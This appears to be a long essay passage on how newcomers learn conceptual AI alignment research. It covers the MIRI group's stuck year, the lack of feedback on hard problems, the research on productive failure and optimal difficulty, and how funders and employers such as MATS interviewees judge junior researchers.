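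The calculation also assumes that a failed test reveals nothing about the next idea. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen tells researchers to draw broad conclusions from each failure. For example, he says someone who decides that a chess program is too simple to reveal much about minds should ask whether the same is true of every system that isn't much like a mind. He admits that such broad conclusions are much more likely to be wrong, and he wants people to treat them as hypotheses and argue against them. But a correct one rules out a whole family of ideas after one test. Kwa felt he had learned very little from the directions his group dropped, so the more pessimistic calculation may be more accurate in his case.

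### Starting from two opposed intuitions

Soares taught the MIRI group a method for starting on a problem. The researcher looks for something that seems possible for one reason and impossible for another, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until they resolve the conflict.

Kwa suggested, without being sure of the history, that work on Newcomb's problem fits this pattern. In the problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The money is in place before the player chooses, so taking both boxes looks right because it adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. Yet people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take only the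 closed box nearly always leave with $1 million.

So a principle that seems obviously rational leads to a predictable loss, which rational people should be able to avoid. According to Kwa, researchers made progress once they decided that getting the best expected result mattered more than following principles people had thought rational. They could then invent more test cases and look for subtler problems. Many philosophers would still take both boxes, but the conflict gave everyone something definite to work on.

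Kwa's other example came from a conversation with the researcher Lawrence Chan about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. Theorems showed that this was impossible in general, since many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. But people can guess what others want fairly well by watching them. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley started from that conflict and moved on fairly quickly to theory and experiments. Kwa thought that inverse reinforcement learning had not succeeded in the end, but he still counted it in favour of the method. He guessed that the Berkeley researchers' problem was simpler than MIRI's.

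He divided the method into two steps, finding the conflict and then examining it. The second step seemed to him much like normal research, though harder than average because there are few examples of the relevant systems, and he felt he had become much better at it. He never managed the first step, and he found the intuitions his teammates tried to share either dumb or inscrutable.

The group practised on free will. In their example, a driver called Asher passes a cliff without swerving. Asher felt able to swerve, but could not have done so if the universe is deterministic. Kwa thought this looked like a confusion about the word "could", and he suspected that only people in a certain frame of mind would find it exciting.

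A novice can learn most of the technique and still be unable to begin, because a novice who doesn't feel the conflict has no reason to prefer one next step to another. Kwa wrote that a researcher without an exciting confusion to resolve has no line of attack, and that he didn't know how to get one reliably. A mentor can supply a puzzle, such as free will, but can't make the student find it puzzling.

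### Gillen's small models

Gillen got started by building models small enough for him to see where they failed, such as the Bayes-net agent he described to Bird Concept and colleagues.

An imaginary gardening robot shows why it is hard for an agent to keep its goal while it learns. The robot's goal is to keep a plant healthy, and its model of the world has three linked variables: watering, the plant's health and leaf colour. Later the robot learns that a soil fungus also affects the plant. If its model is a Bayes net, it can add a variable for the fungus between watering and health without changing the rest. The health variable is still there, so the goal still refers to it.

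Gillen contrasted this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction in which every hypothesis is a complete program that could have produced the observations. These programs share no variables. When a better program replaces the old one, the new one may have no identifiable part that corresponds to the plant's health, so the goal would have nothing to refer to. He warned that the Bayes net solved this problem only some of the time.

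The same robot shows why Barnett's objection about gathering evidence mattered. Suppose its plant turns yellow, and dry soil and fungus are equally likely causes. The robot has time either to water the plant or to apply fungicide, and only the treatment that matches the cause will work. If it chooses immediately, the plant survives half the time, but if it first digs up some soil to check, it can choose correctly every time.

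But digging doesn't cure anything by itself, so the robot can recognise the value of digging only by predicting that it will see the soil, change its beliefs and then pick the right treatment. The model therefore has to include planning by a future version of the robot that knows things the current one doesn't. Some of the older MIRI work that Gillen came to respect, on "Vingean reflection", is about how an agent can reason about a more capable one, including its own future self.

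Each fault in a model gave Gillen something to do next, so he could begin without having the right question. Most of the models were sketches he reasoned about on paper, assuming unlimited computing power, though they were usually small enough that the group could have programmed them.

His main bottleneck was making the model concrete. Problems felt small and easy to patch until he wrote out a tiny version and tried to patch it. The version had to be simple enough to work through by hand but still contain whatever had puzzled him. He expected that knowing more toy models would have helped. A beginner can learn these by working through examples, but Kwa could not say the same of Soares's intuitions.

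A toy model makes a problem more tractable, but the researcher still has to check that it is relevant to the original problem. Wentworth's earlier essay *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) describes some people who never make an idea concrete and others who make it concrete too early, with makeshift definitions. A researcher could stop the gardening robot's goal from changing by forbidding the robot to learn anything new about plants. The model would then be easy to analyse, but it would not show how an agent can learn safely.

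### Flinching

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth gives a different explanation for why newcomers end up on easier problems. His invented researcher, Carol, is studying the vault problem. She notices how much trouble tampered sensors cause and briefly wonders whether someone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. Wentworth considers this her first thought about the real difficulty. Within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start, and she turns back to something easier by reflex.

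Carol finds reasons for working on an easier problem after she has chosen it. She may add a simplifying assumption and insist that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version will bring useful partial progress, or that it will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether her choice is justified, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He expects that if someone argues her out of one reason, she will soon give another. Argument therefore won't change the habit, but she probably will change it if she can see how to start on the harder problem.

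This is why Wentworth sets the standard at a physics postdoc. He reports that physicists who understand the hard parts tend to see footholds immediately, and he has in mind the sort of people who attended Iliad's theory conference. They see footholds mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, so they can spot a resemblance to a problem from another field and borrow the tools that worked there. A doctorate is not required, and Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree.

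The evidence for this is weak. People who go to a conference on alignment theory have often already found something to work on, so they are a poor guide to what physicists in general would see. Barnett, the physicist in the MIRI group, was as stuck as everyone else for most of the year, though he is only one person and had no doctorate.

One reviewer of the essay dismissed the account as "armchair psychologizing" about why other people disagree with Wentworth, and found the idea of recruiting smarter people uninteresting. Wentworth had apologised in advance for speculating about what goes on in researchers' heads, but the objection is serious because the theory is very hard to test. Carol would give the same reasons if she had thought carefully and decided that the easier problem was the best place to start. Mathematicians have long simplified hard problems and solved the easier version first.

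Wentworth does mention one piece of evidence from outside alignment, a workshop run by Raemon, one of Kwa's interviewers, in which people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in one attempt. Apparently they very reliably introduced an assumption and then claimed that the level was impossible without it. That makes it believable that people habitually make the first of Carol's excuses. But a player who gives up is always wrong because the puzzle's designer guarantees that a solution exists, and Carol has no such guarantee.

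Aiming at the "most important problems" can also be a way to avoid doing anything real or frightening, as Eli argues in *Eli's shortform feed*, a page of informal notes. Trying to make a start-up succeed is scary because it can visibly fail. The goal of reducing extinction risk is so vague, and feedback on it so distant, that people can't hold themselves or each other accountable for it. So a newcomer who stays on the core problem for a year is not necessarily braver than Carol.

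Without settling these psychological questions, Carol can check herself by writing down what her easier version leaves out and what result would send her back to the full problem. For example, she might assume that one camera is always accurate, note that this fails if the thief can reach every camera, and plan to weaken the assumption once she has a method that works. If she can't write down anything like this, she is probably working on a different problem. Benson-Tilsen would prefer that she admit she doesn't want to make the sacrifices that working on the hard parts requires. He thinks it is unhealthy to take a job a step or two away from the hard parts and then strain to believe that it addresses them.

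### When being stuck is part of the work

Gillen and Benson-Tilsen would object that being stuck is much of the job. Gillen pointed out that solving concrete problems takes a small part of the time, and that most directions don't lead anywhere useful. Benson-Tilsen tells people to stay with the fundamental questions "for however long it takes". Einstein is the natural example for this side, since he took about ten years to get from his first puzzle about light to special relativity. But few people remember the physicists who puzzled for ten years and found nothing, and Einstein published other papers along the way.

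A month without a solution proves little. A better test is whether the researcher's question has changed. Gillen's went from how to keep a goal fixed, to how an agent can seek evidence, to how it can predict its own planning, and each time he could explain what was wrong with the previous version. If a researcher has the same question in week six as in week one and can't name anything they have ruled out, the time is probably being wasted. This test doesn't show whether a researcher whose question keeps changing is building lasting skill.

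Benson-Tilsen's exercise of inventing a complete proposal and then finding how it fails gives even a stuck newcomer something to do, because it doesn't require knowing where to start. A commenter on Eli's page thinks people greatly exaggerate how hard it is to get feedback on alignment ideas, and cites this exercise as something they could try but don't. The feedback is limited, though. A researcher learns that a plan fails but not whether they are any closer to one that works, and a beginner criticizing their own proposal may miss a flaw that an experienced critic would see at once.

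### Deciding in advance when to stop

Kwa thought that the average author at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, would drop an opaque, intractable problem for something that would produce a paper. Alignment researchers have less freedom because they are pursuing a particular goal, but he still considered it reasonable for them to give up and try another angle. The problem may depend on theory that doesn't exist yet, or on facts about future AI systems that nobody knows.

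Gillen was also wary of getting stuck forever. To decide whether to continue, he mostly asked himself how excited he still was after imagining an outsider's view and arguing with people who disagreed. This resembled Soares's advice to the group to pursue whatever source of hope felt most real. Both approaches are weak because a person at a dead end may still feel hopeful. Gillen also had a sounder plan, which was to test his competence on similar problems and use the results to judge whether to give up.

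A researcher can also write a stopping rule before starting, when there is less to lose by being honest. It might read: "By the end of week three I will have an example where my definition gives the wrong answer, or a proof for the simplest case. If I have neither, I will write a page on why and choose something else." Without that page, an abandoned direction would leave no record. Refine's short cycles worked roughly this way.

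The best time limit depends on how quickly a researcher can recognise a good idea. In the earlier calculation, cutting each test from three weeks to a week and a half would halve the expected wait to about 37 weeks, provided that the researcher still recognised every usable idea. If the researcher missed half of them because of the hurry, the wait would go back up to 75 weeks, so the shorter limit is better only if the researcher still recognises more than half. Some ideas would always need longer. Hebbar's direction still had no formally defined problem after about three months, and he was still somewhat excited about it. A sensible rule would therefore allow an extension when the question has become more precise.

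In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Holden Karnofsky describes constantly having to revise his goals while working on open-ended questions, such as which charity to support and whether life has improved over time. He says laziness and impatience are among the vices that help. A newcomer who has been told that a problem is the most important in the world may need permission to be impatient with it.

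Frequent meetings also help simply by speeding up feedback. Raemon suggested that feedback on confusing research should be faster, less noisy and richer, and the short weekly meeting Kwa wanted would at least have made it faster. A mentor who visits every six weeks can't tell a newcomer within a day that an idea is irrelevant.

The mentor's advice also matters. For very motivated students, Benson-Tilsen recommends firm but extremely abstract advice, like that of a climbing coach who suggests trying more kinds of moves without saying where to put a foot. This leaves students free to find new ways of thinking, and it probably suits those who are already making progress. Kwa wanted someone to spoon-feed him concrete computer science problems, though he recognised that this hardly suited a project meant for deconfusion. A mentor could compromise by suggesting a first step and letting him look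 for the next.

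## Why research skill may not grow without feedback

A newcomer who spends a year stuck on a core problem might expect the practice to make them a better researcher. Whether it does depends on how practice builds skill.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives a widely used answer to the question of when to trust an expert. Klein had studied experts whose quick judgements were good, such as fire crew commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

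In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern they have met before, and the memory supplies the answer. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

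The nurses could learn this because infections produce early signs, and because they saw many infants and soon found out which ones were ill. So Kahneman and Klein require both a regular environment and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The two requirements are connected because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

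Without these conditions, people can become confident without becoming skilled. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as sure that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein concluded that people can't tell a correct intuition from a faulty one by how it feels.

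That is a reason to be cautious about the MIRI group's accounts of what they learned. Gillen may well be right that he learned a great deal, but he would probably feel much the same if he had mainly become good at thinking about the problem in Soares's way.

### Is conceptual alignment research regular, and does it give feedback?

The psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise among professionals such as mathematicians, physicists, chess masters and livestock judges, and poor performance among others such as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Some conceptual alignment research belongs with mathematics. Much of the field consists of definitions and proofs, and a researcher who proves small theorems about idealised agents can usually learn within days whether a proof holds, and can try dozens in a year.

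It is much harder to learn whether a theorem matters for the safety of real AI. Suppose a newcomer concludes that a training plan would keep an extremely capable AI honest. Nobody has built that AI, so nobody can tell the newcomer whether they are right.

Kahneman and Klein describe a similar difficulty in long-term political forecasting, where highly experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the environment, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Alignment may be more orderly than political history. People who work on agent foundations generally hope that all capable agents share some simple principles. If they do, a researcher could eventually learn to recognise those principles.

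Kwa was doubtful, and told Bird Concept and colleagues that simple principles behind biochemistry would have seemed just as plausible to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann worked out from theory that living things must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but scientists needed X-ray data to find the structure of DNA. Kwa later added that this story lacked important context. Theory did help, since Erwin Schrödinger argued in 1944 that the hereditary material must be a stable molecule with an irregular structure, and the discoverers of DNA's structure credited him. So alignment may be regular enough for people to develop expertise in it, but nobody knows yet.

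Researchers clearly get too little feedback on their large judgements. If each idea takes three weeks to test, a full-time researcher gets about 17 results a year, whereas a chess master learns to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about a decade of serious play. Many of the 17 would hardly count as results. When the MIRI group dropped a direction because it looked intractable, they never found out whether someone else could have made it work. This may be why Kwa felt he had learned so little.

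Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and his hunches came true. An influential mentor could have a milder form of this problem. If the mentor calls a direction hopeless, students avoid it, so it produces no results and the mentor appears to have been right.

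Expertise in one part of a job also doesn't guarantee expertise in the rest. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal in most professions, and that both experts and observers have trouble seeing the limits of an expert's skill. A beginner may therefore trust a theorist too much about which theorems are worth proving, because the theorist is rightly known for their proofs.

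### How often should a learner succeed?

Gillen objected that turning confusion into concrete problems was the skill the group was there to learn. Kwa replied that, if so, they had chosen problems where this step was too hard. He thought people learning anything should probably pick a difficulty at which they succeed at least half the time, and the group was succeeding less often than that.

Kwa gave no evidence for the figure, but a simple calculation supports something like it. Suppose a learner finds out only whether an attempt worked. If the chance of success is p, the result provides an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, when p is one half. If only one idea in 25 is usable, as in the earlier made-up example, the average is about 0.24 bits, so the learner would need about four such attempts to get as much information as from one attempt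 with even odds.

However, the calculation assumes that failures come without explanation. A failed attempt that shows exactly where the reasoning went wrong can teach more than a success, and the faults Gillen found in his small models were often of this kind. The success rate therefore matters most when failures are uninformative.

The best-known figure for optimal difficulty is higher than Kwa's. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, calculated that a certain type of learner improves fastest when it gets about 85% of its answers right. In their standard example, the learner sees a screen of dots, most of them moving at random, and has to decide whether the few that drift together are going left or right.

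The learner perceives a true signal of strength Δ plus random noise, and answers wrongly when the noise is large enough to reverse the signal's direction. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the learner's precision is β = 1/σ, then the error rate is F(−βΔ), where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The learner improves by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting itself in whatever way reduces errors fastest. The speed of learning at a given moment therefore depends on how much a small gain in precision would reduce the error rate, which is Δ × p(βΔ), where p is the height of the bell curve.

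Extra precision helps little when the signal is very strong, because the learner rarely makes a mistake, or when there is almost no signal, because the learner is guessing. It helps most in between, at βΔ = 1, where the error rate is F(−1), or 15.87%.

Wilson and colleagues tested this in simulations of three learners: a very simple neural network, a two-layer network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even or as small or large, and a model of how monkeys learn the dots task. All three learned best at around 85% accuracy, but other noise distributions lowered that figure to 82% or 75%.

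These results don't give mentors a success rate to aim for. In a task with two answers, a guess is right half the time, so a learner kept at Kwa's 50% could not improve at all. In research, a guess almost never works, and succeeding half the time is a good record. The simulated learners also got feedback after each of thousands of trials, and the experimenters could adjust the difficulty exactly. A fellow completes one or two projects, and nobody knows beforehand how hard they are. Wilson and colleagues left open what happens in tasks with more than two categories, which are still far simpler than research.

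Kwa's rule makes more sense for the steps within a project, such as finding a counterexample to a definition or proving a special case. A fellow who spends two days on each can attempt 25 steps in ten weeks, and could succeed at half of them even if the full problem stays unsolved.

### Struggling before being taught

Research on "productive failure" is the best evidence against making practice too easy. In these studies, one group of students first tries to solve a problem that requires an idea they have not yet learned, such as how to measure the spread of a set of numbers. They usually fail, and then a teacher explains the idea. The comparison group hears the explanation first and practises afterwards.

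An ETH Zurich article, *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), summarises the main review of this research, a meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur. They combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies, mostly in mathematics and mostly with secondary-school pupils and undergraduates. Students who struggled first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) on tests of understanding and of applying an idea to new problems. That would put the average student in this group ahead of about 64% of the others. The two groups did about equally well on tests of carrying out a procedure.

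The advantage was larger when teachers followed the method closely, for instance by building the lesson on students' own failed solutions. Sinha and Kapur also estimated an effect of 0.87 from the distribution of statistically significant results, but 0.36 is the more cautious figure.

*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* also describes a university course that offered such exercises before five key lectures each semester. About 60% of the students did them. Historically about 55% of students passed the course, and the success rate was 20 percent higher among those who did the exercises. But these students had volunteered and were probably more motivated to begin with, so the controlled comparisons are better evidence.

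In these studies, somebody who already knew the answer taught it to students soon after they failed, often within hours. Failing seems to help by making students notice what they are missing, which prepares them to understand the explanation. A mentor could reasonably cite these studies in favour of letting newcomers fail at something hard, but nobody can explain the answer to an open problem. A newcomer who struggles with one for a year therefore misses the lesson that made failure productive in the studies.

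Among the exceptions in the meta-analysis, children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better when the teaching came first, possibly because they knew too little to make useful attempts. Teaching first also had a small advantage for general skills, such as changing one variable at a time in an experiment. One proposed reason is that students working alone on such skills can't tell which of their steps are mistakes. Beginners in conceptual research have much the same difficulty.

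Gillen got something like full feedback on his work when he found that MIRI's older papers dealt with obstacles he had just run into. He could get this feedback because part of his problem already had a partial answer, which he had not yet appreciated. A mentor could deliberately arrange the same experience.

### What finished projects teach, and what core problems teach

People develop some research skills mainly by finishing projects. They learn to cut a question down to fit the time available by seeing how badly they misjudged the last one. They learn to design experiments by getting a result that two theories explain equally well. Code and proofs expose many errors during the work, but writing improves only after a reader has misunderstood a draft.

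Researchers also have to learn to tell when a result is real, often by first believing one that turns out to be false. For example, in the project on getting true answers from language models, some methods detected political leaning rather than accuracy. Those methods might have looked successful on an ordinary dataset, where the two could be correlated.

The MIRI group felt that it lacked this background. Kwa's main lesson was that general research experience is real and takes time to acquire, which he had not fully believed when others told him. He told Bird Concept and colleagues that someone on the project should have had more of it. For his next project, he looked for collaborators with a doctorate in a computing subject or two papers at top machine-learning conferences. He would advise anyone in his former position to get a few years of research experience first, and said that deep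 knowledge of another field, such as modern machine learning or microeconomics, might also help.

Gillen agreed that more experience would have helped, though he said this is always true. He thought the group had sometimes paid too little attention to existing research. At other times he had spent too long on irrelevant papers when he should have worked on the problem from scratch. By the later months he mostly got the balance right, so people can learn some ordinary research judgement while working on a core problem.

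Conjecture reported that, while working on hard questions, some of Refine's participants became more productive at writing and others at developing ideas. They probably improved because they kept finishing small pieces of work and getting comments on them. If so, a newcomer can practise writing on almost any subject, as long as the project regularly produces something for other people to read.

Working on core problems seems to be good training in finding flaws. Even Kwa, the group's most critical member, said that Soares's original essay on the sharp left turn now felt perfectly natural to him, though he gave it less than an 80% chance of being basically true. He had also learned two common reasons why proposals fail: an AI may start to examine and change its own thinking, and its concepts may stop meaning what its designers intended. Barnett had learned to anticipate Soares's objections.

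Finding flaws in proposals gets better feedback than most conceptual work, because a critic can often describe a specific case in which a proposal fails. For example, anyone can check that the "human simulator" in the vault problem defeats the obvious training plan. But no single case can show that a proposal is safe, so a newcomer may become an excellent critic without learning to recognise a good plan.

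Working on core problems also teaches people to make vague ideas concrete. Gillen said practising with different kinds of small models was a really valuable part of his work, and even Kwa felt he had become better at examining puzzles, though not at finding them.

Another reason AFFINE's organisers value these abilities over the ordinary ones is that they think finding the right questions will be the decisive research skill. AI models are already very good at well-specified problems with a clear test of success, such as coding and technical mathematics, and the organisers expect them to keep improving fastest in those areas. If they are right, a fellow who spends a year learning to code experiments is learning a skill that AI will increasingly perform.

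That is a good argument against spending a year on coding alone. But the organisers also warn that people find it very difficult to evaluate intellectual work they can't do themselves, and this applies to experiments as well as philosophy. Someone has to notice when an AI has carefully measured the wrong thing. As AI makes results easier to produce, knowing which ones to believe becomes more useful, and finishing experiments is still a good way to learn that.

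### Practising when the real answer is unavailable

A newcomer who can't find out whether an idea would make advanced AI safe can still get other kinds of feedback, most obviously a mentor's criticism. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, suggests listing research ideas and asking a respected mentor to rate each one. He says the ratings are usually worse feedback than carrying out the ideas, but a person can get far more of them. A mentor might rate twenty ideas in an hour, more than a researcher could test in a year.

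Neel Nanda, who also studies the inner workings of models and has mentored many newcomers, gives similar advice in *How I Think About My Research Process*. He thinks people learn to choose research directions by trying things, making predictions and checking which were right, and that a mentor can speed this up considerably by giving them examples to learn from.

Mentors can reliably teach what they have had a chance to learn, such as how to spot an unclear definition or a confounded experiment. But they may have had almost no feedback on whether an approach to superintelligence will work. On that question, a student who learns to predict a mentor's ratings has learned only what the mentor thinks. Students should therefore ask for the reason behind a low rating and, if possible, for a case in which the idea fails, which they can check themselves.

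Even this kind of feedback can be slow. Aiden Ament helped run a weekend workshop for 15 people, mostly undergraduates, who wanted to test their aptitude for theoretical alignment research. They worked in pairs on open problems, discussed their ideas with Kwa, then at MIRI, and gave presentations at the end. The organisers thought the work was impressive, and the participants strongly recommended the event. But when Ament wrote it up, the teams were still waiting for experts to assess their written proposals. Ament also thought that progress in theory can feel nebulous, which puts some people off before they start.

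Criticism helps only if people feel able to give it. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously. Everyone takes two minutes to write down why, and then they share their reasons, starting with the leader. This makes doubts easier to voice, which would have been useful in the MIRI group, where Kwa was afraid to raise many of his disagreements. However, the exercise can't reveal objections that nobody in the room has thought of.

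Newcomers can check their work more reliably on problems that someone else has already solved. A mentor could describe the diamond in the vault and ask a newcomer to design a way of training the model to tell the truth. After a week of attempts, the newcomer would read the original report and compare its counterexamples with their own. This closely follows the productive-failure method because the obvious proposals fail for known reasons, even though the full problem is open.

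The main doubt about practising on solved problems is how far the skill carries over to other work. *No Evidence of Transfer of Learning Between Problem-Solving Tasks* reports that people who practised puzzles in which they applied a set of rules to reach a goal found efficient sequences of moves more often, but it found no evidence that this helped them with puzzles that used different rules. Research is much broader than a laboratory puzzle, so the result is only a warning, but it favours practice that closely resembles the later work. Solved problems also tend to come with a clear question, so they give little practice in finding one.

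Gillen planned to practise on problems as similar as possible to the ones he cared about. His list of practice problems included proving when optimisation algorithms can be trusted, and toy problems with easy kinds of self-reference. He had just written the list and had not yet turned it into specific exercises. Some teammates disagreed about which items were relevant.

Another item on the list was to build a small simulated world and give an agent a goal that is hard to observe, such as keeping ten berries in a closed jar that the agent can't see into. The designer isn't allowed to give the agent a ready-made variable for the number of berries. The agent has to infer from other evidence that the berries exist, and the designer has to specify the goal in a way that still refers to them.

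A small model like this can fail clearly and quickly, because the simulation records the true number of berries. If the agent fills the jar with pebbles to reach the right weight, the designer sees at once that the goal was defined wrongly. A newcomer who writes down a prediction before each run can also check whether their judgement is improving. But they learn only about that simulated world, and a definition that worked perfectly for berries might fail with an AI that forms far richer concepts.

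Soares told Kwa that if he saw a way to solve alignment with experiments on a small language model, he would be running them. That is a fair reason not to expect a toy problem to yield a solution, but a newcomer can still learn from an exercise that doesn't solve alignment. According to Soares, Kwa had felt that his own side projects were fake. With the berry jar, Kwa would at least have learned within a day or two whether his definition worked.

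## What fellowships, funders and employers reward

Funders and employers who don't know an applicant usually judge them by output that is easy to assess, such as a paper, a proof or working code. A newcomer may learn a great deal from a year on a core problem and still have none of these to show. They will then struggle to get funding for another year, even though a year without a result on a very hard problem is almost no evidence of low ability.

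### How much an employer learns from a failure

A year without a result on a core problem can be weak evidence about a junior researcher's ability. In an invented example, 1,000 juniors, of whom 100 are strong researchers and 900 are ordinary, each spend a year on a core problem. If 5% of the strong researchers and 1% of the ordinary ones produce a result, 5 strong and 9 ordinary researchers succeed. Of the 986 who don't, 95 are strong. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, an employer who meets one of the 986 should lower the probability that this person is strong only from 10% to 95/986, or 9.6%.

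If the same 1,000 people instead work on a tractable problem, on which 90% of the strong juniors and 50% of the ordinary ones succeed, 540 people get a result. Of those, 90 are strong, so a result raises the estimated chance that a junior is strong to about 17%. Of the 460 who fail, only 10 are strong, so a failure lowers it to about 2%.

Failing on the core problem therefore does little damage to a junior researcher's reputation, but an employer with three vacancies will start with the candidates who have a 17% chance of being strong and may never reach those at 9.6%. Candidates with a result on the core problem would rank above both groups, since 5 of the 14 people who get one are strong (36%), but few juniors can count on getting one.

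With these numbers, strong juniors lose by choosing the core problem. An employer's estimate of the probability that a junior is strong would average about 15% for strong juniors who work on the tractable problem, compared with 11% for those who work on the core problem. Ordinary juniors do slightly better on the core problem, at 9.9% against 9.4%, because failure there reveals so little about ability. Employers thus have some reason to suspect that a person who has spent years on a very hard problem is using it to hide being ordinary.

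The calculation also assumes that the employer knows how hard the problem was. An employer who mistakes it for a tractable one will put the unsuccessful junior at 2%. Employers can also read a paper and judge its quality, so an excellent result on a tractable problem should raise the estimate well above 17%.

### Alice, Bob and the next grant

Wentworth describes how this sort of judgement could affect a whole field. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Alice, the newcomer who leaves the vault problem after a few months, has a counterpart called Bob. He has the same sort of computer science degree and chooses to work on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. After a few months Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress. He continues, and his funders keep paying him.

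Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether alignment succeeds. That is hard to measure, but anyone can see that Bob has results. In another version of the story, Alice keeps trying until she burns out or her funders notice that she has produced nothing and stop paying her. In both versions, the field can fill up with people like Bob without anyone being foolish.

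This kind of selection works quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people start on core problems and 100 on tractable ones, and that at each round funders renew funding for 30% of the first group and 80% of the second.

| Funding rounds completed | Left on core problems | Left on tractable problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | 9 | 64 |
| 3 | 3 | 51 |
| 4 | 1 | 41 |

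The field began evenly divided between hard and tractable problems. After four rounds, about 98% of the remaining researchers work on tractable ones, although nobody chose that outcome. If the remaining researchers become mentors and grant reviewers, they will probably favour the kind of work they know.

Wentworth believes something similar happens inside AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build very capable AI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other holds a view that could be loosely interpreted as justifying racing, and the company adopts a distorted version of it. Even a reviewer who disliked most of the essay agreed that people at the companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

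The same reviewer cited the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. If so, Wentworth is holding alignment to an unusually high standard. But Gao's point is about whether a field can survive such incentives, and it doesn't solve Alice's problem of finding a salary.

The MIRI group fits part of the story. Most of its members left the core problem, but they found other work in the field, as Alice did. Six people are too few to show how common this is, and the numbers in the table are only as reliable as the guess that funders and employers prefer tractable work.

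### What employers want

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. They sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" are good at running experiments quickly and learning from them. "Connectors" have original ideas that link theory to experiments, and Christiano was one example. "Amplifiers" know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects. A newcomer whose mentor sends them to a core problem is roughly training to be a Connector.

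Most organisations wanted Iterators, and few showed much interest in Connectors. Small organisations wanted Connectors least, because a Connector had usually founded the organisation to pursue an idea and needed people to help test it. Most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. One interviewee said a new "big ideas" person would need really good ideas, since many people who offered big ideas did not have good ones. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals on a few promising existing directions to proposals on many speculative new ones.

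MATS was nevertheless receiving many applications from would-be Connectors. Yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones, who could not refine their ideas or find leadership positions in the job market at the time. Pure theorists had even fewer options, because most of the Connectors in the report could also design and run experiments, and Yams and colleagues saw few openings for theory unconnected to current AI methods.

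A commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The comparison is fair, because an organisation that already has a direction can't say how much the field would gain from a better direction. But newcomers looking for jobs have to apply to existing organisations.

MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, although most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Their main difficulty was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Even organisations with money could not take on many beginners, so they looked for people who needed little supervision.

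Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, employers relied mostly on having worked with the candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they trusted. MATS reported that these outweighed credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one interviewee complained, every professor says their students are brilliant.

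This is better news for someone stuck on a core problem than the Bayes example suggests. Suppose a mentor gives a top rating to 60% of strong juniors and 20% of ordinary ones. Among the 1,000 juniors, 60 strong and 180 ordinary ones would get it, so a top rating would raise the estimated chance that a junior is strong from 10% to 25%. That raises the estimate more than finishing a tractable project did, and a mentor can give the rating to someone whose project failed.

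But the rating is worth little unless it comes from someone employers trust who has seen the junior researcher work. A newcomer in the MIRI group's position, with a mostly absent mentor and little contact with outsiders, lacks both a paper and the usual ways to earn an endorsement.

Both sets of interviews come from MATS, which trains researchers and so has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships are crucial to hiring. But MATS also reported criticism from some interviewees, who said that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

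### What happened to MATS fellows

The best available figures on later careers come from an alumni survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025. It had 123 respondents, and the breakdown by cohort covers 106 of them. A separate tracker counts publications by fellows whether or not they answered the survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the tracker's results, and the last column below converts them to percentages.

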